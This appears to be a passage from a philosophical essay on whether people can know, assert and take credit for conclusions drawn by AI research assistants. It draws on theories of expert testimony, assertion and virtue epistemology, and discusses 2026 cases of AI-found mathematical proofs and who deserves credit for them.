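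One could reply that the chain ends in the assistant itself. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes large language models as increasingly able to pursue epistemic goals autonomously. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) holds that AI systems construct arguments, weigh evidence and form conclusions, though it uses these words to interpret what the systems do and leaves open whether they have minds. A good assistant can take Dan's place if having the evidence means having read both studies and being able to argue correctly from them, but this is much less clear if it also means being convinced by them. Hardwig writes that the chain must end with "someone" because opinions about opinions can't establish a truth, but an assistant that reads the studies does more than pass on opinions.

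### Reliability in place of a person

On the stricter reading, the chain is broken because the analyst in case C relies on reasons that no person holds, much like the colleagues who trusted the fraudulent researcher. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) makes a related argument about what it calls evidence about evidence. Knowing that a human expert wrote a text gives the reader more evidence that its view is worth thinking about than knowing that a language model produced the same words. But this depends on how good the models are. If a model's arguments in some field turn out to be sound more often than those of most experts, learning that it wrote a text should raise the reader's confidence.

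Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that no person has to hold the reasons for an algorithm's output. According to his computational reliabilism, the output is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it, without anyone having to explain the algorithm's inner workings. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives an exact version of this view, in which a person is justified in accepting a system's output as adequate for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task. One of its examples is a system that detects fractures in medical images.

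*Grounds for trust* (2019), an earlier defence of computational reliabilism, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who can't access and survey all the steps of the justification. By that definition, the cardiologist's reasoning is opaque to her patient, and much of the charm experiment was opaque to each of its authors. So opacity to the user can't distinguish an AI from a human expert.

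The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 supports the reliabilist reading, since it gave mathematicians excellent grounds for accepting the theorem before they could explain why the argument works. Radically collaborative science also supports it, because people have good reason to trust a model that nobody fully understands if its predictions keep coming true. If justification failed wherever nobody could reconstruct a step, it would fail in those sciences too. It would be strange to accept their results and reject an AI's equally well-tested ones.

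But the system has to be reliable at the specific task. Researchers can compare a fracture detector's output with confirmed diagnoses and count the errors. They have no confirmed answer to whether later start times raise grades, and few similar policy questions have answers settled enough to score an assistant on. A good record at finding facts on the web is weak evidence that the assistant weighs conflicting studies well, and its maker may since have replaced the version that earned the record.

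On this definition, a person can also be justified without having any reason to give. If the assistant is reliable, the analyst is justified even if she knows nothing about its record. Hardwig requires more, because he says a layperson needs good reasons to believe that the expert has done the inquiry. Reliabilists come closer to this requirement by looking for reliability indicators, which are signs that a system is reliable. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* proposes that one such indicator is complementarity, which means that a human and an AI do better together than either does alone. An analyst who could point to such signs would have something like the patient's reasons for trusting the cardiologist.

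Even a proven track record provides only part of what a person at the end of the chain can. It gives people grounds for believing an answer but doesn't explain the answer. Bugg could explain to Hardwig how the experiment worked, and he could probably have found out who was responsible for a doubtful number. The assistant can write an explanation on request, perhaps a very good one. If the analyst can follow and judge it, she is beginning to hold the reasons herself; otherwise she is relying on the track record again.

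### The analyst in Eve's place and in Dan's

In case C, the analyst is in Eve's place. If the chain is broken, she can rely on the findings that the summary correctly attributes to Bob and Carol, but not on the conclusion. If reliability can replace the missing person, she can also rely on the conclusion, provided the assistant is reliable on this sort of question. At present she has little means of telling whether it is, and the quality of the prose won't help. *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that people often treat a model's fluent output as authoritative knowledge, and a fluent summary is poor evidence that anyone or anything conducted the necessary inquiry.

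On either reading, she did not originate the conclusion or grasp the full reasons for it. The same was true of Eve when Dan was a person, but Eve's director could have telephoned Dan.

The analyst can't easily fall back on "we know" either. Hardwig's community includes Dan, who drew the final inference. Without him, the others have published all the pieces but haven't reached the conclusion, individually or together. A group that knows the conclusion would have to include the assistant or a reader who has understood the assistant's argument.

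In case B, the analyst is that reader. She takes Dan's place and checks the step from Bob's and Carol's findings to the conclusion. If she understands it, a person again holds the reasons for that step, so both readings allow her to rely on it. She still depends on Bob and Carol for their findings, as Dan did. She also depends on the assistant for any studies that contradict these two, which Dan might have known about from years in the field. She can check every step of a draft without noticing that it leaves out a study.

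Hardwig's doubts about laypeople apply to her as well. If she lacks the training to judge Bob's statistics, she may change a correct step because it looks wrong to her, which would make the argument more her own but also worse. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) advises users to weigh an authoritative AI's output together with their own reasons, but this won't prevent such mistakes if she can't tell which of her reasons are good.

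## Testimony: whether an AI's output is anyone's word

Eve has only Dan's word that later start times raise grades. Her belief comes from testimony, which is one person telling another that something is so, usually outside a courtroom. When Dan tells Eve his conclusion, he vouches for it. She can ask him why he believes it, and if he is wrong, he shares the blame for her mistake. The analyst in case C also reads a sentence that looks like someone telling her something. If nobody has told her anything, she isn't passing on another person's word when she writes her memo.

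### What a speaker adds to the evidence

One view is that Dan's word is evidence like any other. Schmitt calls this view evidentialism in *The Assurance View of Testimony*. In its simplest version, Eve notices that Dan says something, knows he is usually right about such things, and infers that it is probably true, much as she might infer from a wet pavement that it has rained.

Philosophers disagree about how much a hearer has to know about a speaker to be justified in believing him. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the main positions. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists hold that she may believe what people tell her unless she has reason to doubt it. One problem for reductionists is that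 a traveller seems justified in believing a stranger's directions to her hotel, although she knows next to nothing about him. Against non-reductionists, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines someone finding a notebook dropped by aliens, which appears to be in English and contains an account of hungry tigers eating some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the account, but it would be odd to believe it.

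A new user of an AI research assistant is like the traveller in that she gets a helpful answer to her question. But the traveller has a lifetime's experience of people and knows roughly why a stranger might mislead her. The new user knows much less about why a language model might go wrong, which puts her closer to the finder of the notebook.

According to the assurance view, a speaker gives her hearer an assurance rather than evidence. In *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005), Hinchman describes a woman who tells a man that it is noon because he plainly needs to know the time. He slights her if he has no doubts about her watch but gives her word no weight, though not if he ignores what he only overhears her telling someone else. Hinchman explains the difference by treating telling as an invitation to trust. The speaker takes on part of the responsibility for the hearer's belief, and he is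 entitled to ask her for a reason if someone challenges him about it. Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) similarly distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. For Moran, the speaker makes her words a reason to believe by openly assuming responsibility for their truth.

Lackey's objection to the assurance view involves an eavesdropper. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. If you and Evelyn know the same things about your friend and are equally good at judging what people say, her belief seems as well justified as yours, even though your friend assured only you. But if the shop turns out to be closed, only you can complain to your friend. So evidentialism may be enough for deciding what to believe, while the assurance view better explains who has to answer for the claim.

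### Why philosophers exclude machines

Lackey reserves testimony for persons, who have intentions, desires and motives, though she uses "person" broadly enough to include some animals. On her definition, someone testifies that something is so by making an act of communication if, at least partly because of its content, she reasonably intends it to convey that information or others reasonably take it to do so. Lackey calls the definition disjunctive because either condition is enough. The second covers writing such as Sylvia Plath's diaries, which inform their readers although Plath did not write them for readers. Without the restriction to persons, it would seem to cover the assistant's report too, since the analyst can reasonably take the report to convey that later start times raise grades.

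Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, collects three reasons that philosophers give for excluding machines:

- Intention: a testifier must intend to testify, and machines have no intentions.
- Normative assessment: a testifier must be someone whom others can judge as a rational and responsible agent. When a computer gives false information, as the philosopher Sanford Goldberg points out, people blame the programmer or the way they used it, but not the computer.
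- Trust: a testifier must be someone whom a hearer can trust, and trust, unlike mere reliance, is something that another person can betray.

Plath's diaries already count against requiring that testimony be intended to inform anyone. The point about trust seems to depend on the one about normative assessment, since it makes little sense to accuse something of betrayal if nobody could blame it for anything. The argument therefore depends mostly on normative assessment.

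Testimony doesn't depend on the speaker's belief. Lackey describes a creationist teacher who tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus* because the textbooks say so, although she doesn't believe it. Her pupils can apparently learn it from her. A group can also testify to something that none of its members believes. The encyclopedia entry's example is a 2002 report by the 47-member United Nations Population Commission. Different members knew about the population trends in North, Central and South America, but none of them had put the three together until the report came out.

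An assistant that combines Bob's finding with Carol's likewise states something that no person has concluded. Unlike the assistant, the Commission can explain or correct its report, and the council it advises can demand that it do so.

### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, make responsibility the centre of a general argument about machines. It has two premises and two conclusions:

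1. To assert a claim is to take responsibility for it, which includes justifying it to people who challenge it.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines do not assert anything.
4. So a machine's output, by itself, gives nobody a reason to believe what it appears to state.

Sparrow and Flenady named the testimony gap after the responsibility gap, the worry that nobody can fairly answer for what an AI does. They think people often notice only the responsibility gap. Debates about autonomous weapons, for example, focus on machines that kill. But they consider it no less troubling when a system merely lists targets that soldiers routinely attack, because the system has in effect told people whom to kill.

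The claim that asserting means taking responsibility comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that a judgement commits a person to other claims and to actions. Someone who says that an object is made of copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity. If a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but shows no sign of grabbing a toy and leaving, Brandom concludes that she can't really mean it. His account fits a politician who reads out a ghostwritten speech without believing it, because journalists can still hold the politician to it. It fits less well when a five-year-old reports that her grandmother is at the door. Her parents will take her word for it, though they wouldn't hold her fully responsible if she was wrong. Perhaps responsibility comes in degrees, in which case assertion may too.

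Sparrow and Flenady appeal to remorse and punishment to explain why machines can't be responsible. People distinguish remorse from irritation by someone's face and tone of voice, so they couldn't tell whether something that looked like a filing cabinet felt either. Sparrow and Flenady admit that this explanation is controversial, but their argument would work with any other reason for denying that machines are responsible.

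An AI assistant can already do part of what a responsible speaker does. If the analyst asks why it preferred the large study to the small one, it will give reasons, and it may withdraw a claim she shows to be wrong. But she can't hold it to account if its reasons are bad. Sparrow and Flenady say in a footnote that ChatGPT can report that red things aren't green, but that it can't stop at a red light and nobody can hold it responsible for failing to. AI systems that drive cars do stop at red lights, so what a machine can do depends on what its makers connect it to. The company, not the software, still has to answer for a car that doesn't stop.

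Even if machines do not assert anything, their outputs can give people reasons to believe things, because assertions are not the only source of such reasons. A thermometer outside the kitchen window that reads −5°C gives someone a reason to put on a coat, although it asserts nothing. Brandom concedes this in his example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" when it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby because the squawk goes with the colour, as a photocell's response goes with light. But in his view she can't treat the squawk as a claim and use it as a premise, as she could if a person had said it.

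The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker makes a similar concession about automated announcements at railway stations, which she calls "fake testimony". She thinks a passenger who discovers that no live person is speaking still has as much reason to believe what she hears as she did before.

Sparrow and Flenady can reply that someone has already vouched for these devices. The railway vouches for the times its loudspeakers announce, and the maker of the thermometer vouches for its readings. In their view, people who think they are relying on a machine are relying on another person. But another person's word isn't always needed. Someone who finds an unmarked thermometer in a shed can compare it with one she knows to be accurate, and after a few weeks she has good reason to believe its readings. Sparrow and Flenady would say that she now vouches for it herself. That is fair, but her reason to believe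 the readings is the record she observed, and her vouching doesn't add to it.

An argument can also give someone a reason without being anyone's word. In case B, the analyst checks each step of the assistant's draft, and if the steps hold up, it doesn't matter to her whether anybody asserted them. Sparrow and Flenady think that a machine's output has no conceptual content until a person takes it up. Even if they are right, the analyst has taken it up, so she can use the reasoning she found in it.

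So the argument supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. A machine's output can be evidence and can contain a good argument, but it isn't by itself anyone's word. This is enough to affect authorship.

They argue that an output has the force of testimony only if a person vouches for it. She doesn't have to explain how the machine works. It may be enough that she has watched it perform reliably over time and that her peers respect her judgement. They compare this to common law, in which a judge who departs from precedent has to justify it to later judges, who may revoke the decision. A community can likewise decide that it was wrong to let people rely on a machine, so permission to rely on one is never final. They also borrow the philosopher John McDowell's distinction between an excuse and a justification. If someone vouches for a claim and answers a challenge by saying "the machine said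 so", she has offered only an excuse. To justify the claim, she would have to give reasons for thinking the machine reliable.

A railway can vouch for its loudspeaker announcements because it knows what kind of announcements they will be and can check them against the trains. A company that makes an AI research assistant may vouch for the product in general, but nobody there has considered whether later school start times raise grades.

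### Assertion, AI-testimony or something else

Like Sparrow and Flenady, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) deny that AI systems assert things. In *AI assertion*, they argue that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing something and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A language model trained only to continue text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness, or for staying close to sources, may give a model's outputs a descriptive function, but the model still fails the second requirement. AI research assistants presumably belong in this second group.

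When users rate an answer as bad or switch to a competitor, the sanction falls mainly on the company, and it is unclear that the model is any worse off. An AI with its own reputation and something to lose would be a harder case.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that assertion depends on mutual respect. Cooperative speakers are disposed to consider what the other person wants from the conversation and to speak accordingly, which Almotahari calls discursive respect. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, anyone who receives this respect owes it in return. A man who walks away while his friend is mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation or an apology, but a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still answering owes it nothing. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot never had discursive respect for her. Because people pass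 on knowledge through this kind of cooperation in the central cases of assertion, present-day chatbots can't make assertions, on this account.

The weak step in the argument is from what people owe a chatbot to what the chatbot can do. An assistant might reliably take account of what the analyst wants to know, and she might still owe it nothing because nothing she does can harm it. Almotahari answers that a disposition that created no obligations would be too unlike respect to play the same role. But an opponent could accept that nobody can wrong a chatbot and still say that it makes assertions. Almotahari lists many philosophers who think chatbots make assertions, and grants that the disagreement is partly about how to use the word "assertion".

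Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, given that passengers learn from it in the same way. Almotahari denies that they learn in the same way, because an employee who makes the announcement with care for the passengers is an informant, while the computer may be more like a reliable clock. This distinction is hard to believe for gate changes, since few passengers consider whether the announcer cares about them. It is more plausible for a disputed question such as school start times, because an adviser who didn't care about getting the answer right for the analyst could pick convenient studies and still write fluently.

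Freiman's 2024 paper suggests a separate category, AI-testimony, for cases in which three conditions hold:

- The output states a proposition, or the user can infer one from it.
- An AI generated the content and an algorithm delivered it, with no other person directly involved.
- The user experiences it much as she would experience testimony from a person.

A chatbot that looks up the current number of vaccinations and reports it meets all three conditions. A defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction doesn't, because a person composed the words. Similarly, when a phone reads out a brother's text message, the testimony is the brother's. Freiman traces responsibility for AI-testimony to the people and institutions behind the AI, and doesn't claim that the testimony makes the AI itself responsible for anything.

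The category is useful because people do form beliefs in this way. Freiman reports a change of mind about affirmative action after a conversation with ChatGPT about immigration, which is very similar to case D. But the formal definition, as written, doesn't require the AI to be reliable. Someone gains knowledge by AI-testimony under this definition if the three conditions hold and the proposition is true, so a chatbot's lucky guess would count as a source of knowledge.

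Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that the definition may also exclude too much. A student has several language models write essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks one and submits it as her own. Her professor realizes she didn't write it but still learns something about Soviet media from it. This looks like an interesting case of AI-testimony, even though a person was directly involved in choosing the text.

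Bell prefers to keep the ordinary concept of testimony and to treat an AI as if it were a testifier whenever the differences don't matter to the question. Someone choosing between two AI systems, for instance, can ask about their track records and biases, as she would with two human experts. Whether the systems have intentions matters little to that choice, but it matters a great deal to authorship that an AI can't be sincere and has nothing at stake if it is wrong. Treating the AI as a testifier can therefore help an analyst decide how far to believe a report, but it would mislead her about who had vouched for it.

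Another proposal, from Ted Mark's abstract in a 2026 UC Irvine conference booklet, is that a language model can reliably report what an expert would say in response to a question. One of his conditions for the model's output to justify a belief is that the expert has asserted the claim in some utterance. This fits the parts of a report that restate what Bob and Carol published, but not the conclusion the assistant drew by combining their findings, because no expert has asserted it.

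### The first person to assert it

On all these accounts, no one has vouched for the combined conclusion. The analyst may not notice, because the assistant's report reads as though someone had. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that in ordinary conversation people treat chatbots as informants by default. People argue with chatbots, get annoyed when they are evasive and cite them in discussions, and the systems encourage this by using the first person, apologising and correcting themselves. The evidence is partly introspective, and the paper allows that researchers and other sophisticated users may treat the outputs only as data to check.

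When Eve tells her director what Dan told her, Dan has already asserted it. Her director can hold her responsible for the claim, and she can ask Dan for his reasons. Even a speechwriter can assure the politician in private that the figures are right. In case C, nobody has given the analyst that assurance. When she writes "Later start times raise grades" in her memo, she is the first person in the chain to assert it, although she did none of the work that led to it. In the past, the first person to assert a new finding had usually helped to work it out.

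This applies only to what the assistant added. If a paper it cites already concludes that later start times raise grades, the analyst is passing on its authors' word, provided that the assistant reported it correctly. She is the first to assert a conclusion if it came from the assistant's inference or its weighing of the studies. A single paragraph of a report can contain both kinds of claim, and she may have to open the sources to tell them apart.

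Being the first to assert a conclusion doesn't make the analyst in case C its originator or give her grounds for it. Butlin and Viebahn discuss how people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions, which count as assertions by the person on whose behalf the system produces them. *Upholding Epistemic Agency* (2026) argues that automated speech used in public justification should rest on grounds that people can challenge, not on confidence alone. The analyst can sincerely promise to stand by her memo and still be unable to tell her director why it is true.

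In cases A and B she also asserts the conclusion herself, but she can answer her director with her own reasons. In case D, she doesn't need anyone's word if a better argument changed her mind. If she gave way to a confident tone, she treated the reply as the word of someone who knew, although there was no such person.

She could also write a more cautious memo. Hinchman points out that a speaker can assert something while preventing the hearer from taking it as an invitation to trust. If the analyst writes, "An AI report that I haven't checked concludes that later start times raise grades," she vouches for what the report contains, but not for its conclusion. If her director then tells the school board, without the qualification, that later start times raise grades, the director is the first person to assert it.

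## Credit: whose achievement is an answer the AI found

Suppose later start times do raise grades, so the sentence in the analyst's memo is true. In case C, an assistant found the studies, weighed them and drew the conclusion. Epistemologists would ask whether the analyst deserves credit for her true belief, meaning whether she is right because of her own ability rather than luck or someone else's work. Virtue epistemologists explain knowledge by the knower's abilities, and many of them think that someone who doesn't deserve this credit doesn't know the conclusion.

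### Sosa's archer

Ernest Sosa explains the idea in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007) by comparing a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target because of the skill. Suppose a good archer shoots well, a gust blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back into the bullseye. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, since the wind put the arrow there.

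A belief aims at truth in the same way. It is apt if it is true because the believer is competent, and for Sosa apt belief is knowledge, at least of a basic kind. This explains why a lucky guess is not knowledge.

In Case A, the analyst reads the papers, weighs a large study against a small one and seems to get the right answer because she is good at reading studies. But suppose the search ranking hid unfavourable studies that were just as convincing. With a different ranking, she would have read those and concluded the opposite, with the same skill. Her belief is then true and adroit, but its truth is partly due to the ranking, as the archer's hit was partly due to the wind.

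### Truetemp's implant

Keith Lehrer described a famous test case in *Theory of Knowledge* (1990). A surgeon implants a tiny device in the head of Mr Truetemp, who knows nothing about it. The device measures the temperature very accurately and makes him think of the result. He doesn't know why he thinks about the temperature so often, has never compared his thoughts with a thermometer, and accepts them without reflection. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer thinks it is obvious that Truetemp doesn't know that it is 104 degrees.

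The case is awkward for anyone who thinks a reliable process is enough for knowledge, because Truetemp's device has an excellent record. Virtue epistemologists can explain that he lacks knowledge because he is right thanks to the surgeon who built a good device, not through any ability of his own.

Readers are less sure about Truetemp than Lehrer was. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg reported in 2008 that people were more willing to say he knows the temperature if they had just read about someone who clearly didn't know something, and less willing after a clear case of knowledge. The verdict alone is therefore weak support for an argument. The explanation is more secure because it concerns why Truetemp is right, whether or not we call his state knowledge.

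The analyst in case C is better off than Truetemp because she knows where her conclusion came from and can compare it with another source or ignore it. But if she has never checked how well the assistant weighs conflicting studies, she has little more evidence that it does this reliably than Truetemp has that his implant is accurate.

### Asking the way in Chicago

In "Why We Don't Deserve Credit for Everything We Know" (2007), Lackey objects that if knowledge requires credit, people may know much less than they think. Her example is Morris, who gets off a train in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees how to get to the Sears Tower. The passer-by knows the city extremely well and tells him it is two blocks east. Nearly everyone would say that Morris now knows where the tower is. But he is right because the passer-by knows Chicago, and he picked her more or less at random.

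A defender of credit can lower the requirement until Morris meets it, but Lackey replies that people who clearly lack knowledge will then meet it too. In an example from Roderick Chisholm, a woman looks into a field, mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, out of sight behind a hill. Her eyesight contributed at least as much to her belief as Morris's judgement of strangers did to his, yet she doesn't know there is a sheep.

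I think most virtue epistemologists would answer that her eyesight explains why she has the belief but not why it is true. It is true because of the hidden sheep, which she never saw. In Morris's case, competence does explain why the belief is true, but most of that competence belongs to the passer-by.

John Greco defends this kind of shared credit with an example from football. Ted receives a brilliant pass in front of an open goal and taps the ball in. His team-mate did the hard part, but Ted still deserves some credit. If the pass had bounced in off his head while he was looking the other way, he would deserve none. Sosa similarly allows that the competence behind a true belief may belong to a group, with the believer supplying only part of it.

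Case C could resemble either kind of goal. Morris would have asked someone else if the passer-by had told him that the Sears Tower was in Milwaukee. The analyst might likewise have rejected a report that relied on one study of university students. If so, her judgement helped her reach a true belief. If she would have copied "Later start times lower grades" into the memo just as readily, her only contribution to being right was her choice of assistant. That choice can also take skill. Someone who has tested three assistants on questions she could answer herself, and kept the best one, has done more than Morris did at the station.

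The passer-by can take the rest of the credit for Morris's belief, but it is less obvious who gets the rest of the credit for the analyst's. It could go to the AI system, since competence in Sosa's sense is a disposition to succeed at something, and a system might have that without having a mind. It could also go to the people who built the system, or to Bob and Carol, whose studies it read.

### When a device becomes an ability

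Pritchard thinks the original requirement was too strong. In a 2010 article on extended cognition, he requires that a person's success be creditable to her cognitive agency to a significant degree, even if her ability isn't the main explanation. He also requires her to have integrated the process behind the belief into her cognitive character, roughly the settled abilities she uses to form beliefs.

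Otto's notebook can pass this test because he set it up, keeps it current and uses it sensibly. Truetemp's device fails. Although it is artificial, it could become one of his abilities, much like a new sense, if he learned what it was, checked it against thermometers for a few months and came to rely on it for good reason.

In articles such as "Knowledge and Cognitive Integration" (2014), Orestis Palermos argues that integration requires the person and the device to keep affecting each other. One of his examples is a system that helps blind people perceive objects by touch, in which a camera controls a grid of small vibrating points on the skin. The wearer moves the camera, feels the pattern change and moves the camera again. This interaction also allows her to notice if the system goes wrong. Palermos doesn't require her to be able to argue that it is reliable.

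This gives a more sensible result than the conditions Clark and Chalmers drew from Otto's notebook, which seemed to make the assistant most fully part of the analyst when she accepted its summary unchanged. Integration in Palermos's sense depends on her being alert to failure. She is more integrated with the assistant in case B, where she sends back corrections and sees how the draft changes. A user in case C who has learned over three years with one assistant that it gives large studies too much weight might have some integration. Someone who asks a single question for a single memo has almost none.

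Krist Vaesen argued in 2011 that even good integration doesn't guarantee credit. He describes Sissi, an experienced airport baggage screener whose scanner sometimes adds a fake weapon to the image of a suitcase to keep screeners alert. One day she spots a real bomb that she might well have missed on her old machine. Vaesen thinks she knows the bomb is there, but that the credit belongs largely to the people who designed the scanner. Sissi still seems to meet Pritchard's weaker requirement, because she did recognise the bomb. It would be harder to argue that a screener meets it if her machine recognised the bomb and turned on a red light, which is closer to case C.

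### Beliefs that someone holds autonomously

In *Autonomous Knowledge* (2022), J. Adam Carter uses variations on the Truetemp case to argue that knowledge also requires a person to hold the belief autonomously, and that whether she does depends partly on how she came to have it.

Imagine two analysts who hold the same beliefs about school start times and can defend them equally well. One spent last month reading the studies, while the other had the beliefs implanted overnight, without using her own powers of thought. Their present states of mind don't differ, but on a view like Carter's their histories matter, and only the analyst who did the reading holds her beliefs autonomously.

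A person can hold a belief autonomously without having reached it alone. Morris relied on a stranger, but he understood what she said and could have disbelieved it. The analyst in case C normally meets this standard for the same reason.

Case D is harder. If a better argument changed the analyst's mind, there is no difficulty, because it did so through her own reasoning. If a long and confident reply wore down her tentative view, her reasoning played a much smaller part, though it wasn't bypassed as it would be by a surgeon fitting an implant. Carter's requirement is clearest in extreme cases like the implant. For ordinary cases, it may be more useful to return to the example of the archer and ask how much of the change was due to anything the analyst was competent to judge.

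### Knowing and understanding

Pritchard also separates knowledge from understanding. A father knows that faulty wiring burned down the family's house, and he tells his young son. According to Pritchard, the son now knows what caused the fire but doesn't understand why it happened, because he has no idea how wiring could start one. He can get the knowledge largely through his father's efforts, but understanding is always an achievement of the person who has it.

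Similarly, an analyst who has discovered nothing still achieves something when she works through a report's reasons until she can explain why Bob's finding about sleep applies to twelve-year-olds.

### Finding, checking and understanding a proof

These achievements are easier to separate in mathematics than in the question of school start times, which nobody can settle by checking an argument line by line. In mathematics, one party can find a proof, another can check it, and years may pass before anyone understands it. Mathematicians also use "credit" in a different sense, to mean recognition as a discoverer. Someone who works through Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes deserves credit in Sosa's sense for believing the theorem, but no recognition for discovering it.

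A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. For decades computer scientists had looked for a method that finds it in time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. They had a method without randomness that was very slightly slower, and one that was fast enough but used randomness. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*.

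The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes three researchers on how they got their result. They say that OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra generated all the main ideas, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the same problem.

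By their own account, Khanna, Putterman and Song did not originate the main ideas. But they know that the algorithm works, and they deserve credit, in Sosa's sense, for knowing it, because they are right as a result of skilled checking. If simplifying the proof took ideas of their own, they also originated part of the version that people will read. Their paper is an example of case B with experts in the analyst's place, and experts are less likely to "correct" a step that was right.

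The division can be less clear. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), a paper on a related problem, reports that its authors developed the ideas behind two theorems through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra. An idea that comes out of a discussion may have no single originator, and the people involved may not remember who first said what.

OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture was found and checked much faster than people could understand it. Christopher Sogge proposed the conjecture in 1991. It implies that waves can focus very intensely only for brief periods, and that the focusing is much weaker at a typical moment. Human mathematicians proved it in two dimensions in 2019. Yang (2026), in a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, writes that OpenAI obtained a proof for every dimension from its model on October 18, 2026, and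 had a version in Lean the next day. The key to the proof is a newly constructed auxiliary equation.

A week later, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data". OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand the new results. One of these results refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logical problems. According to Yang, OpenAI invited experts including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi to lead the work on it. Both had helped to propose the hypothesis and had published on it for 30 years. If they explain why it is false, that explanation will be their achievement, even though an AI found the refutation.

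On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse*, that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. One of them established the unique games conjecture, which Moshkovitz had been trying to prove for as long as Aaronson had known her. The proof had a Lean certificate, but she told him it felt like something written by a person on psychedelics, with a lot of name-dropping of earlier work.

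DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that results released in this way are not yet part of mathematics. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem comes to be believed through a social process, in which people read, criticise and generalise it, and use it in their own work. That process depends on human attention, and they fear that 722 manuscripts will exhaust it.

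They have a point about understanding, since a proof that nobody reads explains nothing. They are much less convincing about whether to believe the theorems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Axiom Math recently used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof that fills tens of thousands of pages. The AI found 96 minor, correctable errors that the social process had let through in 47 published papers.

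By late November, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was assuming that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise, though it might take years to understand the solutions. He is in Morris's position with respect to these theorems, but he has a much better reason to trust his source, because the companies have repeatedly backed their claims with Lean certificates. So he deserves some credit for believing the theorems, but he doesn't yet claim to understand them.

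### Prompting for a proof and buying one

Mathematicians have no settled way of assigning credit for results that AI finds. On November 20, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson reported that Levent Alpöge had gotten Anthropic's models to prove the hypothesis. Four days later he called it Anthropic's proof, and a day after that "the Alpöge/Anthropic proof". Appointments and grants depend on who gets the credit.

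*A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) describes how someone could exploit this. Existing paper mills sell fake research papers, and one study it cites attributes at least 2% of all submissions in the sciences to them. A new kind of mill could have one AI system pick out questions that mathematicians care about, have another try to answer them, and sell the successful answers as papers. These papers would be correct, and no step in journal review would reveal the purchase or show whether the buyer knows what the paper contains. An AI detector wouldn't help, because the buyer could rewrite the text.

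The mathematician Giovanni Mongardi drew a more radical conclusion in a comment on that post, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon. Everyone condemns buying a finished paper from an outsider, he wrote, even if the buyer then rewrites it and learns its content, but some people accept putting a known question to a language model, understanding the answer and writing it up. Mongardi thinks it would be impossible to tell the two practices apart, so nobody can claim authorship of any result in a world where AI proves results.

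This could mean only that a journal can't find out which of the two happened. That seems true, since the paper may be identical and both people may be able to explain it. A talk wouldn't show which happened either. Dolores-Cuenca points out that a bad talk may only reflect stage fright, inexperience or a language barrier.

But perhaps there is no important difference between buying a proof and getting one from a model. The most obvious difference is that the buyer hides where the proof came from, while Khanna, Putterman and Song say openly what the model did. But a buyer could be open about it too. A paper that began "I bought this proof and have checked it" would be strange but honest, and nobody would call the buyer the discoverer. It is hard to see why typing a known question into a model should earn more credit.

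Mongardi seems right about who found the result, at least when the question was already known and the person did little more than prompt the AI. But he goes too far if he means authorship in every sense, because someone who has understood an AI's proof grasps the reasons and can answer for the result. The same is true of someone who bought a proof and mastered it, so on Mongardi's argument, checking and explaining a result can't show that someone found it.

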